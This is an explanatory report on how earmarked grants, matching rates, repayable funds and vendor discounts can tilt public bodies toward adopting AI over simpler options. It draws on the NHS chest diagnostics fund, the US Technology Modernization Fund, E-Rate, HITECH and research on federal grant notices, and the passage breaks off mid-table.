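# How grants, budgets and vendor discounts influence public bodies' adoption of AI

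## How can funding push a public body toward AI?

Government departments, councils, hospitals and courts buy artificial intelligence (AI), software that learns patterns from data and uses them to sort, predict or write. A hospital might use it to flag suspicious X-rays, and a benefits office might use it to rank claims. Often they pay for it with money restricted to certain uses, such as a grant from a ministry's AI fund, or a vendor supplies it for next to nothing. This support can help an agency start using a useful system years earlier. It can also lead the agency to buy AI when a shorter form, a few more clerks or ordinary software would have done the job about as well for less.

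### How the money arrives

Public bodies spend most of their money on running costs, such as pay, licences and maintenance, which recur each year. They cover these from an annual budget, their own taxes and fees, or regular transfers. Separate, one-off project money pays for a building, a new IT system or a pilot (a limited trial to test whether a system should go into regular use) and then stops, so a body with plenty of project money can still be unable to fill a vacancy.

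When one level of government funds another, the conditions vary. The OECD's *Classification of intergovernmental grants* separates earmarked grants, which the recipient may use only for a specific purpose, from grants that it can spend as freely as its own tax revenue. Capital grants may be used only for capital spending. Discretionary grants follow no fixed rule and are often temporary. A typical AI fund is earmarked and discretionary, and tends to cover one-off costs.

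In 2023 NHS England, which runs England's public health service, launched the AI Diagnostic Fund to put AI tools for chest X-rays and CT scans into hospitals. According to *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025), the fund provided £21m and covered 66 of the 124 acute trusts, the organisations that run general hospitals. The money was for AI, so a trust that would rather have hired more radiographers had to pay them from other funds.

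Funding that can be spent only on AI runs against an older trend. In the 1990s, many OECD countries moved away from earmarked and matching grants toward block grants, which are lump sums with few conditions (Bird and Smart, 2009, *Earmarked grants and accountability in government*). Bird and Smart argue more broadly that a grant's structure affects both who does the work and how they do it.

A matching grant pays a share of a cost, called the matching rate, if the lower level of government pays the rest. At a 60% rate, a £1m system costs a council £0.4m. In *On the effects of intergovernmental grants*, a survey of the economics, Lago, Lago-Peñas and Martinez-Vazquez (2024) explain that matching matters more than the sum involved because it makes the subsidised thing cheaper relative to everything else the council could buy. This gives the council a reason to switch toward it. An unconditional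 grant gives the council more money without changing relative prices. The effect of an earmarked grant with no matching depends on what the council already planned to spend. If it was going to spend that much on AI anyway, the grant frees its own money for other things and behaves much like an unconditional one. If it was going to spend nothing on AI, the grant makes AI free while the alternatives still cost full price.

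Repayable funds are closer to loans. The US Technology Modernization Fund pays for projects to modernise or replace federal IT. Agencies receive the money over three to five years and must hit benchmarks before more arrives, according to the Congressional Budget Office (2026). They repay it from their annual appropriations, typically within five years of the first transfer. The General Services Administration, which runs the fund, announced in *TMF Strengthens Longevity Through Enhanced Repayment Model* (2025) that it was shifting toward full repayment for new projects. Full repayment removes most of the subsidy, but it still lets an agency start a project whose upfront cost would not fit into one year's budget. The fund's authority lapsed in December 2025, and Congress then extended it only to 30 September 2026, according to GovCIO Media's *Technology Modernization Fund Awaits Congress’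 Next Move*. Because agencies cannot count on the fund staying open, they have a reason to apply with whatever project is ready.

Vendors can also act as funders by offering promotional prices, which are temporary and far below list price. The one-dollar AI deals for US federal agencies are the extreme case.

The funding notice for a competitive grant can also encourage AI use without a rule that reserves the grant for AI. The notice is the published document that sets out the grant's purpose, scoring criteria and restrictions. In *One Bad NOFO?*, Bateyko and Levy (2025) read US federal notices and found that agencies promoted AI in the descriptive passages, even though very few notices had any AI-specific scoring criteria or restrictions.

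### Tilt, and the option it displaces

Funding tilts a public body's choice when the body picks a different option because of how the options are funded rather than their merits. The difference is relative to what the same body would have chosen under neutral funding, meaning the same help on the same terms whichever option it picked. Nobody can observe that other choice, so tilt always has to be inferred.

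Funding's push toward AI matters most where the public body had an adequate non-AI option, meaning one that meets the same need to the required standard at a comparable or lower lifecycle cost. Lifecycle cost covers everything from purchase to retirement, including monitoring and leaving the supplier. The option does not have to match AI on every measure. If the law gives claimants a decision within 60 days and a simpler method delivers one in 50, that method is adequate even if AI could deliver one in 30. Where no such option exists, a subsidy may still draw a body into a project it would be better off without, but it has not displaced a good alternative.

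The agency's decision fits on one line. Let B be an option's benefit, C its total cost, and S the help that is available for AI and for nothing else. The agency picks AI when

B(AI) − C(AI) + S > B(other) − C(other)

S counts in the agency's calculation but not in the public's. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's official guidance on comparing ways to spend public money, treats grants and subsidies as transfers. The payer loses what the recipient gains, so transfers in themselves leave society no better or worse off. The public would want the agency to apply the test in the line above without S.

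The two tests disagree only when AI is the worse option by less than S. If AI was already better, the subsidy is what economists call deadweight, because the agency would have bought AI without it. If AI is worse by more than S, the agency turns the money down. A large AI fund may therefore change no decisions, and a small one can lead agencies to choose the worse option where the two are close.

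### A claims backlog

An invented agency has three years to clear a backlog of claims. It could buy an AI triage system, which sorts claims so that staff can settle the easy ones quickly. This would bring a benefit of £1.2m and cost £0.9m, with £0.6m for building the system and £0.3m for running it. Or the agency could simplify the claim form and hire temporary clerks. This would bring a slightly smaller benefit of £1.0m, because claims would move more slowly, and cost £0.4m, with £0.1m for the redesign and £0.3m for pay. Both options meet the required standard.

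Without outside funding, the agency chooses the form and the clerks, which are worth £0.6m net, over AI, which is worth £0.3m. If a fund offers to cover the £0.6m cost of building the AI, AI becomes worth £0.9m to the agency, so the agency chooses it instead. The public still pays for the build, but from a different budget, so it gets £0.3m of net value and is £0.3m worse off than it would have been with the form and the clerks.

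The wording of the fund's offer matters a great deal. The table shows each option's value to the agency, in millions of pounds, under some variants of the offer. The options' value to the public stays at 0.3 and 0.6 throughout.

| Funding on offer | AI triage | Form and clerks | Agency picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.6 | Form and clerks |
| AI fund pays the whole build | 0.9 | 0.6 | AI |
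| AI fund matches half the build | 0.6 | 0.6 | Either |
| Interest-free loan for the AI build, repaid in full after five years | about 0.4 | 0.6 | Form and clerks |
| Fund pays the one-off costs of any option | 0.9 | 0.7 | AI |
| Fund pays 0.3 toward any option | 0.6 | 0.9 | Form and clerks |

With matching, the choice between the options depends on whether the rate is above or below 50%, because half the build cost happens to equal the gap between them. The loan is equivalent to a gift of only about £0.1m if the repayment is discounted at 3.5% a year, the rate the UK government uses for most public projects.

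A technology-neutral fund, which awards money for solving a problem with or without technology, can still favor AI if it pays only for one-off items. In the fifth row, the agency ends up with AI because most of AI's cost is building the system, which the fund covers, while most of the alternative's cost is wages, which it doesn't.

A grant open to all bids can have the same effect as an AI-only grant if AI bids are more likely to win. Suppose the grant is £0.5m, and an AI bid wins four times in five while a plainer bid wins one time in five. The AI bid is then worth £0.3m more on average before anyone has looked at the claims, which is enough to cancel the whole advantage of the form and clerks.

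Funding can lead to the same result even if no one counts the subsidy as a benefit. Under UK guidance, officials drop options that the bodies involved can't afford before they start the detailed comparison. Suppose our agency has only £0.3m of its own to spend. The form and clerks would cost £0.4m, so officials drop that option. AI with the build paid for would cost the agency exactly £0.3m, so it stays on the list. An official could therefore follow the procedure honestly without ever comparing the two.

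The sums so far leave out effects outside the agency. If it builds the triage system and writes up what went wrong, other agencies may save money, which benefits the public but gives the agency itself no reason to act. Lago and colleagues list such spillovers among the standard reasons for one government to subsidise another. In the example, the lessons have to be worth at least £0.3m for the AI choice to break even, so a fund that pays £0.6m for lessons worth £0.1m has still backed the wrong option. Spillovers are a good part of the argument that subsidy corrects slow adoption, and that argument can be right. But it depends on the agency publishing the lessons and others using them, and other hospitals learn far more from the first hospital to try a tool than from the fortieth.

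The benefits are also forecasts. If AI triage would bring in £1.5m, 25% more than the figure assumed here, it would tie with the form and clerks without any subsidy, and above that it would be the better choice. A vendor's forecast could easily differ from a sceptical finance director's by that much, so many arguments about whether a fund distorted a decision will be arguments about B(AI).

### What would count as evidence of tilt

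When an agency adopts AI after receiving an AI grant, the sequence alone is little evidence that the grant caused the adoption. The agency may have been about to buy the system anyway, or AI may have been the best option. Grants also aren't awarded at random, because bodies that already want AI apply for AI money and funders prefer applicants who look ready to use it. Lago and colleagues found the same problem throughout research on grants. The traits and politics that decide who gets the money also affect what the recipient spends, so a simple correlation can mislead, and many of the studies they reviewed did not account for this.

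The most informative way to check whether a subsidy changed decisions is to compare funded bodies with similar ones that got no subsidy. The English chest fund left 58 acute trusts without money in its first round, and these could serve as the comparison group. If funded trusts took up AI far more often than unfunded trusts with similar backlogs and equipment, the money probably changed decisions. However, the imaging networks that coordinated the scheme had to apply, so the two groups differed from the start. Ramsay and colleagues sampled only funded sites in their evaluation, and warn that their lessons may apply less where services buy AI without a financial incentive.

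The fund required data on how chest diagnostics ran before AI arrived. *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight of eleven networks had submitted some. These data allow a before-and-after comparison, but they don't show what the same £21m would have achieved if spent on radiographers' hours, which is the comparison needed to judge the fund's tilt toward AI.

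The chance to compare trusts that have AI chest X-ray tools with trusts that don't is shrinking. Digital Watch's *UK deepens AI adoption in healthcare with new NHS funding* reports that around half of NHS trusts in England already use the tools, and that a further £20m is to bring them to every trust by 2029. That would leave no trusts without the tools for comparison. (The UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* places the new money under the same fund.) Half is close to the share of acute trusts that the first round paid for, which is consistent with adoption having followed funding. But the figure doesn't separate funded trusts from unfunded ones, so it can't show whether that happened.

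Relabelling is another sign to look for, though this point rests on reasoning rather than research. Suppose a council planned a case-management upgrade last year and this year bids for AI money for the same project under a new name. If only the name changed, the fund has inflated the adoption figures but hasn't tilted the council's choice, because the council is getting what it already wanted. If the council added a prediction module to qualify, the fund has tilted its choice towards that module. An investigator would want to compare the bid with the plan from before the fund opened.

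Whether an agency keeps using a system after the funding ends is imperfect evidence of whether it thinks the system is worth the price. Agencies sometimes drop systems for other reasons. The UK government closed some internal AI pilots in spring 2026 to move its expert teams onto other problems, according to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul*. Agencies may also keep spending on systems that have little merit. Lago and colleagues report that many studies find recipients raise spending more when grants grow than they cut it when grants shrink, though some find no such difference. An agency may also keep paying because of lock-in, where it would switch suppliers if doing so didn't cost so much.

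Finally, one can check whether anyone wrote down the alternatives. UK officials are supposed to list a wide range of options, record why they kept or rejected each one, and carry forward a "do minimum" option that just meets the objective, so that reviewers can see whether the more expensive options add anything worthwhile. They are also supposed to choose the solution before deciding how to fund it. An earmarked fund reverses that order, and a file that begins with the grant and contains only AI suppliers is what one would expect if the funding had tilted the decision toward AI. Such a file is weak evidence on its own, because the UK government admits that officials often overlook the options stage on projects of every kind.

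Some of these thin files also have an innocent explanation. Under the same guidance, a local project does not have to justify the national programme above it. If ministers have already decided on a programme to roll out AI, a hospital trust can properly limit its business case to which AI tool to buy. Any comparison of AI with hiring more staff or simplifying the process should then be in the fund's business case, which is the document to ask for.

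## Did subsidies change what public bodies bought before AI?

Governments paid public bodies to adopt new technology long before AI, and researchers have studied two American programmes closely. One discounted internet connections for schools, and the other paid hospitals to adopt electronic records. In both, some institutions got less help than others or none, so researchers could estimate what would have happened without the money. Older research in public finance also examines whether grant money ends up being spent on its intended purpose.

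### Internet connections in schools

E-Rate is a US federal programme that has discounted schools' internet and telecoms bills since 1998. The discount ranged from 20% to 90%, and was larger for schools with more pupils on free or reduced-price lunches. In effect it was a matching grant. For a $10,000 wiring job, a school on the top rate paid $1,000 and a school on the bottom rate paid $8,000.

Goolsbee and Guryan (2006), in *The Impact of Internet Subsidies in Public Schools*, measured the effect in a sample of California public schools. The schools started with very different levels of internet access. According to Education Next's *World Wide Wonder?*, in 1996–97 schools where almost no pupils qualified for the lunch programme had internet access in roughly half of their classrooms, compared with 8% in schools where three quarters or more qualified.

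That gap makes the subsidy's effect hard to see in a simple chart. A school with 8% of its classrooms online has far more room to grow than one with 50%, so poor schools would probably have caught up somewhat anyway. The effect is easier to measure because the discount rose in steps, so two schools with nearly the same share of poor pupils could fall on either side of a step and face quite different prices.

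Goolsbee and Guryan estimate that by the last year of the data, California had about 68% more connected classrooms per teacher than it would have had without the subsidy. About 100 of every 168 connected classrooms, or around 60%, would therefore have been connected without it. Rural schools and schools with mostly white and Asian pupils responded much less to the discount than other schools did.

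The extra connections had no significant effect on test scores, "at least so far". The data stopped about two years after the discounts began, which is early to expect much effect, but later research had a similar result. digiLEARN's *Are slow internet connections holding back American schools?* cites a 2019 study by Hazlett, Schwall and Wallsten that found no significant link between E-Rate money and scores on the SAT, the college entrance exam. digiLEARN also notes that schools need the internet for administration and online tests, so the connections can be useful even if test scores don't rise.

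Goolsbee and Guryan compared schools with larger and smaller internet discounts, so their study can't show what an equally generous discount on tutors would have achieved. Spending the same money on tutoring might have raised scores more, or it might have done no better.

### Electronic records in hospitals

The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act of 2009 paid US hospitals to replace paper files with electronic health records. The money came through Medicare, the federal insurance for older people, and Medicaid, the insurance for people on low incomes. The federal government shares Medicaid's cost with the states at set matching rates. Hospitals had to show "meaningful use" of the records to get paid, so buying the software wasn't enough.

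According to the American Hospital Association (2016), ordinary acute care hospitals could claim under both Medicare and Medicaid, while cancer and children's hospitals could claim under Medicaid only. Rehabilitation, long-term care and psychiatric hospitals could not claim under either.

Julia Adler-Milstein of the University of Michigan and Ashish Jha of Harvard used the excluded hospitals as a comparison group. Their sample, according to the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017), had 4,268 eligible and 851 ineligible hospitals, with data from 2008 to 2015. A hospital counted as an adopter if ten functions, such as medication lists and discharge summaries, were fully working in at least one of its units. Healthcare Innovation's *Health Affairs* (2017) sets out the method, known as difference-in-differences. Among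 eligible hospitals, the share with electronic records grew by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments and 14.2 points a year after. Among ineligible hospitals, growth went from 0.1 to 3.3 points a year. The effect of the payments is the first change minus the second:

(14.2 − 3.2) − (3.3 − 0.1) = 7.8 points a year

The published figure is 7.9 percentage points a year, presumably because Adler-Milstein and Jha subtracted before rounding. That adds up to about 40 points over the five years from 2011 to 2015. *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals* reports that electronic health record adoption among nonfederal hospitals rose from 9.4% in 2008 to 83.8% in 2015, so by this estimate HITECH accounts for a bit more than half of the rise.

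Dranove, Garthwaite and Ody (2015), in *Investment Subsidies and the Adoption of Electronic Medical Records in Hospitals*, estimated a smaller effect. Among independent hospitals (those outside a larger hospital system), adoption grew from 48% in 2008 to 77% in 2011. Without HITECH, they estimate, it would have reached 67% by 2011 and 77% by 2013. The payments therefore added 10 of the 29 percentage points, about a third of the growth, and brought adoption forward by roughly two years.

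### Why the two estimates differ

One reason is that the two teams measured adoption differently. Nearly half of the independent hospitals already had electronic records in 2008 by Dranove and colleagues' measure, but under 10% of hospitals nationally met the stricter ten-function test. A hospital with a partial system could count as an adopter in one study but not in the other. If it used HITECH money to add the missing functions, only the stricter measure would show the change.

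The studies also cover different periods. Adler-Milstein and Jha treat 2011 as the first year of the payment programme and follow hospitals for five years. Dranove and colleagues' main comparison ends in 2011, when many hospitals were presumably still installing systems.

The comparison group is the main reason to suspect that the higher estimate is too high. Psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals do different work from acute hospitals, and they were already behind in adoption. Wolf, Harvell and Jha (2012), in *Hospitals Ineligible For Federal Meaningful-Use Incentives Have Dismally Low Rates Of Adoption*, found that in 2009 about 12% of acute hospitals had at least a basic system, against 6% of long-term acute hospitals, 4% of rehabilitation hospitals and 2% of psychiatric hospitals. The ineligible hospitals were also much more likely to have no plans for some of the main functions. Lawmakers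 had left them out of the incentives partly because of doubts about their readiness.

New technology tends to spread slowly at first and then quickly, so adoption at the acute hospitals may have been about to accelerate even without a subsidy. A difference-in-differences estimate would include that acceleration in HITECH's effect. The estimate could also be too low if the subsidies led software firms to build better products that the excluded hospitals then bought. This was probably the smaller effect, because psychiatric hospitals have little in common with the firms' target customers.

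The cost of each additional adoption depends heavily on which estimate of HITECH's effect is used. HITECH paid every hospital that qualified, including those that would have adopted anyway, and Dranove and colleagues put the cost per additional adoption at $48m. Dividing the roughly $21bn paid to acute hospitals by the 4,268 eligible hospitals in the Michigan sample gives an average payment of about $5m. If HITECH raised adoption by 40 percentage points, the same rough arithmetic gives about $12m per additional adoption. Under either estimate, most of the money went to hospitals whose decision it didn't change.

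### How many of the hospitals were public

HITECH is weaker evidence about public bodies than E-Rate, because most American hospitals are private. In the 2009 wave of the survey Adler-Milstein and Jha used, Wolf and colleagues found that 24% of acute hospitals were public, 60% private nonprofit and 16% for-profit. The public hospitals were all state or local, because the survey didn't cover federal ones.

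Among ineligible hospitals, 46% of psychiatric hospitals were public, compared with 7% of rehabilitation hospitals and 5% of long-term acute hospitals. About a quarter of all the ineligible hospitals that answered were public, a share similar to the eligible group's. Nearly nine in ten of those public hospitals were psychiatric, however, so comparing only public hospitals would mostly mean comparing general hospitals with psychiatric ones.

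Hospitals also seem to have responded differently depending on who owned them. Adler-Milstein told Health Data Management, in *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption*, that the payments "really moved the needle on for-profit hospitals", which had lacked a financial reason to invest. By 2019, 93% of nonprofit hospitals had a basic system, compared with 73% of government hospitals and 60% of for-profit ones, according to *Pre-pandemic assessment*. The independent hospitals that Dranove and colleagues studied include both public and private ones, and the headline figures don't separate the two.

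### Whether the records were worth it

Adler-Milstein told the University of Michigan that HITECH might not feel like money well spent in 2017, given the many problems with the records, but that she believed it would a decade later. That decade is nearly over, and the research is still mixed. *The Impact of Health Information Sharing on Hospital Costs* reports that most studies find health IT improves quality or lowers costs, but one found no effect on either and another found that costs rose.

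Paying hospitals to use technology didn't guarantee that they used it well, either. *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals delivering health services to populations* describes a programme that defined success as completing required processes, such as collecting data and counting secure emails, without requiring any results for patients. Some critics called it a "check the box" exercise. Hospitals adopted the basic functions quickly, but the payments did much less to increase the use of advanced ones such as data-driven decision-making.

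### Does grant money stick?

E-Rate and HITECH made particular purchases cheaper. Many grants just provide money, and economic theory's prediction about these has held up badly.

Suppose a state receives an unconditional grant worth $100 per resident. Its residents are about as well off as if their own incomes had risen by $100, and they would want to spend most of a pay rise on themselves. So the state should spend a little more and return the rest through lower taxes. Inman (2008), in *The Flypaper Effect*, writes the budget of a typical voter as

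I + h·z = x + p·g

where I is the voter's income, z is the grant per head, h is the voter's share of it, x is private spending, g is the amount of public services and p is what each unit of services costs the voter in tax. Only the total on the left affects what the voter can afford. A dollar of grant should therefore do no more for public services than a dollar of income, and usually slightly less, because h is below one for most voters.

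In practice, grants raise public spending by far more than theory predicts. Hines and Thaler (1995) report in *The Flypaper Effect* that theory predicts a rise of 5% to 10% of the grant for most states, while some estimates are close to 100%. The economist Arthur Okun named this the flypaper effect because the money seems to stick where it hits. When Congress divided a federal surplus among the states in the 1830s, politicians already assumed that the states would spend it on public works.

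The main criticism is that the places that get grants often wanted to spend the money already, a problem Lago and colleagues found throughout research on grants. A state whose voters care a lot about roads will push hard for road grants and also spend heavily on roads. Inman describes a model by Howard Chernick in which project grants work like an auction, with the central government funding the places that offer to pay the largest share themselves. Those places value the project most, so a researcher who ignores the auction will overestimate the effect of grants.

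Researchers can get around this by studying grants that changed for reasons unrelated to what the recipient wanted. Inman reviews four such studies, which suggest that some grants raise spending permanently and others only temporarily. Swedish municipalities that had lost just over 2% of their population to out-migration in a decade got extra aid, while those just under 2% didn't, and the extra aid went entirely into spending. American states put about 20 cents of each dollar from a legal settlement with tobacco companies into tobacco control, whereas an extra dollar of residents' income would have added almost nothing. School districts spent all of an increase in federal aid in the first year, but within three years most of it had gone back to taxpayers through lower local taxes.

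Studies of these grants mostly test whether money stays in the public budget. For an AI fund, the more relevant question is whether earmarked money adds to spending in its own area or the recipient cuts its own spending there. The best-known test, Knight's *Endogenous Federal Grants and Crowd-out of State Government Spending* (2002), uses federal highway grants. It used the political power of each state's members of Congress to isolate differences in grants that were unrelated to how much the state's voters wanted roads. It found that an extra dollar of grant raised total highway spending by only about 12 cents, because states withdrew most of a dollar of their own. The margin of error was wide, though, and an increase as large as 90 cents would also fit the data.

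Twenty years later, Leduc and Wilson (2022) reran the analysis in *The Road of Federal Infrastructure Spending Passes Through the States*. They reproduced Knight's result using his data and method. The effect rose to 53 cents when they controlled for national events such as recessions, and to $1.56 when they also extended the data, which had ended in 1997, to 2018. Because political power predicted grants poorly, they also tried predicting them with the formulas that distribute most highway money, which rely largely on road data from three years earlier. This gave an estimate of $1.17, with a much smaller margin of error.

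Knight was right that the older studies were open to bias, but highway grants do seem to increase total spending on highways rather than just replace money governments would have spent anyway. Leduc and Wilson note that results for other kinds of grant are mixed.

### Applying this to AI

These programs suggest that subsidies raise adoption, but that much of the adoption they pay for would have happened anyway. E-Rate accounts for about 40% of the connected classrooms, and HITECH for between a third and a little over half of the growth in electronic health records. A similar share is a reasonable first guess for an AI fund, but it could be far too low for a tool that hardly any public body would buy without help, because the subsidy would then account for nearly all of the adoption.

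The flypaper research probably applies even more strongly to AI grants. A state that receives road money can cut its own large road budget, but a council that planned to spend nothing on AI has no AI budget to cut. An AI grant would therefore increase the council's AI spending even if Knight's original estimate were correct.

Neither technology programme provides much evidence on whether subsidy displaced a better option. A school without a connected classroom was offline, and a hospital without electronic records mostly used paper. The realistic alternative was to adopt later, which is why Dranove and colleagues could express HITECH's effect in years. AI often competes with other ways of doing the same job, such as the simpler form and temporary clerks in the earlier example. If a study found that a fund had produced 68% more AI systems, that result would be the same whether the systems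 replaced nothing or replaced something cheaper that worked. To tell the difference, a researcher would have to track what the funded bodies stopped buying or never bought, which the school and hospital studies weren't designed to do.

The closest thing to an estimate of such waste comes from highway spending. Inman reads a later paper by Knight as finding that the politics of dividing federal road money wasted about 40 cents of each dollar. The figure depends heavily on Knight's model of how Congress bargains, and it concerns how much money went to roads in each state, so applying it to AI would be a mistake.

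The case for subsidy was also stronger for electronic records than it is for many AI tools. Wolf and colleagues point out that nearly a third of Medicare patients leaving acute hospitals go on to another care provider. A record is more useful if the next provider can read it, so one hospital's adoption helps its neighbours. A tool that flags suspicious X-rays works about as well whether or not nearby hospitals use it.

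Getting a technology two years early is also worth less when the technology is changing fast. A hospital that bought a records system in 2011 instead of 2013 got two more years of use from a broadly similar product. An agency that buys an AI system two years early may get a worse and more expensive one than if it had waited, and lock-in may keep it from switching.

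## How do grant terms favour AI?

An agency that needs outside money often starts with the funding notice and designs a project to fit, so the notice's wording can change what the agency proposes. A funder that wants AI can restrict the grant to AI projects, as the English chest fund did, or accept any project but give AI bids extra points. It can also mention AI as an example of what it would like to see, without saying how much that matters. Or it can set technical requirements that only one product meets, which determines the supplier as well as the technology.

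Some grant terms favour AI much more strongly than others. In the claims example, an AI-only fund changes the decision once it pays more than the £0.3m gap between the options. Extra points that raise an AI bid's chance of getting a £0.5m grant from 50% to 60% are worth £0.05m on average, which matters only when the two options are nearly tied. A passing mention of AI in the grant terms should matter even less, unless applicants think reviewers are looking for AI.

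### What US funding notices contain

The broadest evidence on grant wording comes from Bateyko and Levy, who collected notices from Grants.gov, the website where US federal agencies advertise grants. They crawled the site three times between September 2023 and January 2025 and kept only the grants where an agency picks the winners. They excluded defence and intelligence agencies, which have their own AI guidelines, leaving 40,514 complete notices from 2009 to 2024.

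Bateyko and Levy then searched for 13 terms, such as "machine learning" and "foundation model", taken from memos on AI by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). They read the 633 notices they found and excluded those where the term had no bearing on the grant, for instance because it appeared only in a boilerplate appendix. The remaining 407 are 1% of the total.

They sorted the 407 notices by reading the paragraphs around each keyword and building categories from what they found. The main division is between grants that pay for AI itself and grants that encourage recipients to use AI for some other goal. Only the 109 notices in the second row below are of the latter kind.

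| What the agency wanted | Notices |
|---|---|
| Research on AI | 124 |
| Some other goal, with AI suggested as a tool | 109 |
| Teaching or careers in AI | 108 |
| An AI tool as a main product of the grant | 60 |
| Partnerships with AI businesses | 6 |

Most of these notices are weak evidence that grant terms favour AI, because a grant to study AI, or to train people in it, necessarily involves AI. The most relevant notices are those that suggest AI as a tool and the 60 in which the agency wanted an AI tool as a main product. Together they number 169, about 0.4% of all the notices. Up to 2024, then, US agencies rarely steered grant recipients toward using AI, at least in writing, although more agencies began to show an interest from 2018.

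Agencies often suggested specific uses of AI. The Centers for Disease Control suggested machine learning for identifying spina bifida, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed it for finding tenants at risk of eviction, and the National Park Service strongly encouraged applicants to build machine learning tools for cultural preservation. Agencies sometimes recommended AI because it had worked in the same field, and sometimes only because it had worked in a different one, which is a much weaker reason. A housing office might prevent nearly as many evictions by phoning everyone who is two months behind on rent, but HUD's notice does not suggest that applicants check this.

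### How a suggestion turns into points

Agencies mostly put these suggestions in the notice's description of the programme, before the scoring criteria. The suggestions can still affect a bid's score, because reviewers commonly award points for how well the bid serves the programme's goals, and those goals are in the description.

Bateyko and Levy illustrate the problem with a grant for mapping the insides of buildings with lasers. In the grant description, the National Institute of Standards and Technology told applicants to explain how they would use the lasers safely and warn the people inside. It then awarded points for a clear understanding of the programme's goals, but did not mention lasers in the scoring criteria. Applicants had to work out whether the safety plan counted. A cautious applicant would assume that it did, and would presumably also assume that using machine learning counted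 if a grant description praised it.

A suggestion could plausibly become a requirement in practice this way. Nobody has shown how often this happens, because Bateyko and Levy read the notices but not the reviewers' score sheets, and following the suggestion to use AI may not have helped a bid at all.

Some agencies openly favour AI in their grant terms. In one programme, the US Department of Education's special-education office prioritises applicants who use AI to meet the needs of students with disabilities. This puts a school that would rather hire another specialist teacher at a disadvantage to one that proposes software. President Trump also ordered the department in 2025 to support AI education in schools through targeted grants. That order is less likely to skew schools' choices if the money goes to teaching children about AI, which has no non-AI alternative, than if schools have to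 buy AI tutoring to qualify.

Grant terms can also work against AI. Bateyko and Levy found nine notices with explicit conditions on AI, several of which discourage or forbid it. In 2024, the Environmental Protection Agency refused to fund "black box concepts" such as machine learning in a water pollution grant. A State Department bureau told applicants that AI projects were not usually competitive, and later that a programme must not focus on AI without a clear use for human rights. For another State Department grant, officials ruled out AI projects partly because they had nobody who could evaluate them. Many agencies that do fund AI probably have the same problem.

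The other conditions mostly require disclosure. In one 2024 programme, the Department of Energy asked applicants to describe their AI methods and name the staff responsible. The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the Justice Department, wanted grantees to hand over prototypes of anti-trafficking tools at the end of a 2018 grant so that outsiders could audit them.

Nine is a small number next to 407, but many of the 407 notices concern research or teaching, where a special rule on AI would add little. A more useful comparison is with the 25 notices that Bateyko and Levy placed in contexts affecting people's rights. They identified these by looking for grants that resembled the uses on OMB's list of those it presumes need extra oversight. One notice, from 2016, was for tools to predict which people on probation or parole would reoffend. Another, from the US Agency for International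 Development (USAID), was for AI that would use patterns in people's social networks to find those at higher risk of HIV. Bateyko and Levy treat the 25 as cases to investigate, because a notice can't show how much weight officials would give a future tool's output. Grants are exempt from the federal AI risk rules, so limits on AI mostly have to come from a grant's own terms. HUD's terms contained no limits that it could enforce when housing officials used grant-funded cameras to watch their own tenants.

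The counts are almost certainly too low. Agencies don't have to upload the full notice to Grants.gov, and many post only a link. The National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health are missing altogether, probably because they run their own sites, which mostly affects the research category. The keyword list also leaves out older phrases such as "big data". Still, searching full notices catches far more than searching summaries would, since only 68 of the 407 notices had a Grants.gov summary that mentioned AI.

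The counts also do not show how much money is involved. Average award ceilings for AI-related grants ran from $250,000 to $8m at most agencies, but reached $42.1m at USAID and $60.3m at the Department of Commerce, so a single large programme can be worth more than hundreds of small ones. Two important sets of grant terms date from after the period the study covers.

### A federal call for AI projects

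In July 2026 the Technology Modernization Fund (2026), the repayable fund for federal IT described earlier, invited agencies to propose projects that would speed up their adoption of AI. It offered three tracks:

- **Prepare** covers the groundwork, such as reorganising data sets, building tools to bring in new data, and upgrading infrastructure so that it can support AI.
- **Pilot** covers experiments with new tools, using synthetic data or real data in an isolated environment.
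- **Produce** covers tools in regular use. Agencies can put generative AI into low-risk work such as routing tasks and writing documentation, or extend an existing tool to the whole agency.

Agencies had to send a short first proposal by 24 July to be considered for an announcement by 30 September. The call came out in July, so they had just over three weeks at most. The fund asked for "shovel-ready" projects, and an agency that already had an AI plan was much better placed than one that still had to decide whether AI was the right solution.

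The haste arose because the fund's acting director, Jessie Posilkin, had $200m left to invest before Congress's 30 September cut-off, according to FedScoop's *TMF wants to fund AI, faster permitting tech projects*. She also argued that agencies could not wait for ordinary budget and procurement cycles. A stopgap funding bill has since extended the fund (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*), but new investments face another cut-off on 11 December.

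The fund also said that the most competitive proposals would use modern development practices, gather user feedback throughout, and set rules for safe use that can adapt as the technology changes. They would produce something other agencies could reuse, a spillover that can justify a central subsidy. They would also draw on existing federal programmes, including the USAi platform and OneGov, a purchasing programme run by the General Services Administration (GSA). An agency that wants a strong bid therefore has a reason to buy from suppliers that GSA already deals with.

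None of these strengths involves comparing AI with a simpler way of doing the job. The fund's general criteria come closer. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Agency & project fit* says applicants for any kind of project should back up their approach with evidence such as user research, market research and cost analysis. An agency could use that analysis to compare AI with ordinary software, or only to compare two AI products.

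The Prepare track is the least likely to tilt a decision towards AI. Many agencies keep records in old systems that can't exchange data, and the fund wanted projects that would help retire them. Clean, well-organised data is useful for spreadsheet work as well as for AI, so the agency still benefits if the AI later disappoints. The risk is that the agency pays extra for infrastructure that only a heavy AI user would need.

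In the same month, the Technology Modernization Fund put out a second call, for projects to speed up permitting, the process of approving things like roads and pipelines. This call started from a problem. Agencies had to say which service standards their project would help them meet, and they could propose ordinary case-management software. They still couldn't ask for more permit officers, because the fund only pays for technology. The fund told agencies that it welcomed all other proposals, so projects without AI could still apply, but it made clear which kinds of project it preferred.

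### What the calls paid for

On 30 September the fund announced four investments worth about $83.4m. Will (2026) describes them in *New TMF investments* as a response to the two calls. All four include AI, but to very different degrees.

| Department | Amount | Project |
|---|---|---|
| State | $17.3m | AI agents for the help desk, research and scenario planning |
| Agriculture | $10m | One platform to replace ten environmental review systems, with AI to pick out applications for the fastest route |
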